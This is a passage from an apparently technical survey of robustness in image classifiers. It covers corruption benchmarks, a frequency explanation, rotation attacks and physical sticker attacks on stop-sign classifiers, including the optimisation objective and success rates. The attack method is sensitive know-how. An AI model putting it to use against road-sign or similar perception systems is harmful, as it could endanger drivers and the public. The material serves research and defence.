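Whether adversarial training helps with corruptions overall depends on how the results are averaged. It raised average accuracy across corruptions from 77% to 81% but worsened mCE. The mCE here divides by the ordinary network's errors instead of AlexNet's, which gives great weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handled well. On fog, the error rate rose from 10% to 27%, a ratio of 273%, while on shot noise it fell from 32% to 17%, a ratio of 53%.

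The loss on contrast is also uncertain. Ford and colleagues report the same 77% for the adversarially trained network but 92% for the ordinary one, which makes the loss 15 points instead of 5. At the highest severity, they measured 55% for the adversarially trained network and 86% for the ordinary one.

File compression matters even more on ImageNet-C. When Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images and left them uncompressed, training on noise raised Inception v3's accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the benchmark's published JPEG files, it raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network scored 57% on the uncompressed images and 10% on the published ones, although people can hardly tell them apart. So a network can learn to handle one kind of noise very well and still fail when mild compression alters that noise.

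### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues explained the gains and losses by how finely each corruption varies across the image. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, such as a pale sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Natural images are strongest at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it mostly disturbs the fine detail, where natural images are weakest. Blur removes fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mainly alter the broad patterns.

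On this account, training on noise or adversarial examples teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. The network then classifies images well when a corruption damages the detail, but poorly when it damages the broad patterns.

To test this, they added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an L2 length of 4, and recorded the error for each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made the network much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. In another test, they filtered random noise to keep only a narrow band of the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors on this noise as the other two.

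Yin and colleagues found more direct evidence by training a network with a filter in front that removed high frequencies, without using any noise or attacks. Removing this fine detail was enough to reproduce much of the trade-off. Accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on frosted glass and from 73% to 92% on pixelation, but fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast.

The account fails for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. If frequency determined what carries over, this training should have helped with fog, but accuracy fell from 96% to 91% on the mildest fog and from 74% to 46% on the thickest. The noise did not match how fog's waves line up with each other or with the picture. Yin and colleagues suggested that low frequencies are also harder for a network to ignore, because natural images carry so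 much of their information there.

The same measurements help explain why JPEG compression failed as a defence. The ordinary network was vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so an attacker who cannot use fine detail can use coarser perturbations instead. PGD perturbations for this network contained more fine detail than natural images do, but after adversarial training they shifted towards low frequencies.

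AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, which suggests that varied training can avoid much of the trade-off. Yin and colleagues also trained on all the corruptions but one and tested on the one left out. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54% to 90%. Geirhos and colleagues had seen almost no benefit on a kind of noise left out of training, but CIFAR-10-C contains several similar kinds of noise, so Yin and colleagues' network had already been trained on noise much like the kind left out.

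### Rotations and shifts

A rotated photograph can be an accidental corruption or, if an attacker chose the angle, an adversarial attack. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured robustness to both in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. Their strongest attack tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, and succeeded if any of them caused an error.

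| Network | Unaltered | Random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

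The second column gives corruption robustness and the last gives adversarial robustness, over the same set of changes. On MNIST, a random change has little effect on accuracy, but the worst one causes the network to misclassify about three quarters of the digits. L∞ training barely improved robustness to these changes on CIFAR-10 and greatly reduced it on MNIST. Combining rotations and shifts with L∞ perturbations lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects. Accuracy also fell sharply when black borders kept the whole picture in view, so lost corners do not explain the results.

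Gradient attacks worked poorly when the attacker could only rotate and shift the image. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network kept 62.7% accuracy after 200 gradient steps, but only 20.1% after ten random guesses. With just an angle and two shifts to choose, an attacker can search at random quite effectively, while gradient steps get stuck at the many low peaks in the loss. For pixel perturbations, the same result would instead be a warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

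Training on random rotations and shifts raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 58.9%. On ImageNet, it added less than two points and cut accuracy on unaltered images by ten points. Engstrom and colleagues did better by adapting Mądry and colleagues' method. For each training image, they tried ten random changes and trained on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. They also classified several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each test image and used the most common prediction. Together, the two methods raised worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

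### Altered stop signs and a printed turtle

Attacks on physical objects also have to survive natural changes, because the attacker cannot control the camera's distance, its angle or the light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers for a stop sign by minimising

λ · ‖M ⊙ δ‖ + N + the average over photographs xᵢ of J( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M ⊙ δ), t )

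The mask M limits the change δ to the chosen parts of the sign, and N penalises colours a printer cannot reproduce. Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in photograph i, and t is the label the attacker wants. The average covers real photographs of signs from many positions and simulated changes, so one set of stickers has to work in all of them. To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first let the change cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in the most vulnerable places.

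They attacked two classifiers they had built, one for American signs and one for German signs with American stop signs added. The laboratory test used 15 combinations of angle and distance, with distances from 5 to 40 feet. For the road test, they drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth video frame. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the label they intended.

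| Alteration | Classifier | Intended label | Laboratory | From a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stickers like graffiti | American | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | – |
| Black and white stickers | American | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

The attackers had full access to both classifiers, and they cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had in the design stage. With looser, partly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. Counting any wrong label, the American classifier erred 90% of the time and the German one 100%.

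A car also has to detect a sign before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their attack could fool YOLO, a widely used detector. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) still called the altered signs "currently not dangerous" to detectors, though it noted that other attacks work on detectors. The success rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often a real car would have missed the sign.

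Athalye and co-workers made the whole object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes their 3D-printed turtle, which a classifier labelled a rifle or a jigsaw puzzle. They used expectation over transformation with simulated changes in the object's appearance. Eykholt and colleagues objected that simulation alone can miss physical effects and that the printed objects were small replicas. Their own attacks altered full-size objects already in use. Their method also worked on household objects. When they put one sticker on a microwave oven, Inception v3 classified the oven as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs.

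### Whether small-norm attacks are the right test

According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, Gilmer and colleagues proposed in 2018 to change the adversarial problem so that it would apply better to the real world. The objection, which Wong and Kolter also raised against their own certificates, is that few real attackers fit the usual threat model. An L∞ budget describes an attacker who can set every pixel value but has some reason to change none of them by much. A person who wants a car to misread a stop sign can use stickers or cover the sign. The stickers are plainly visible and change some pixels by almost the full range, so they fall outside a budget of 8 levels. Engstrom and colleagues also called pixel-norm perturbations contrived and unlikely to occur in the real world.

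The usual reply is that small-norm attacks are a minimal test. An attacker who can submit any image can make faint changes, so a model that fails against them is not secure. Passing the test proves much less, as the L∞-trained networks' results on rotations show. This reply is convincing for an attacker who uploads files, but weaker for one who can only put stickers on a sign. That attacker cannot make faint, precise changes across the whole picture, so a network could fail the small-norm test and still be safe from them.

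Ford and colleagues add that ordinary corruptions matter for security. If a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image, an attacker who submits 100 copies with fresh noise has a 63% chance of causing at least one error, without computing a gradient or knowing anything about the network. Tests of a system that accepts uploaded images should therefore include at least random noise and small-norm attacks.
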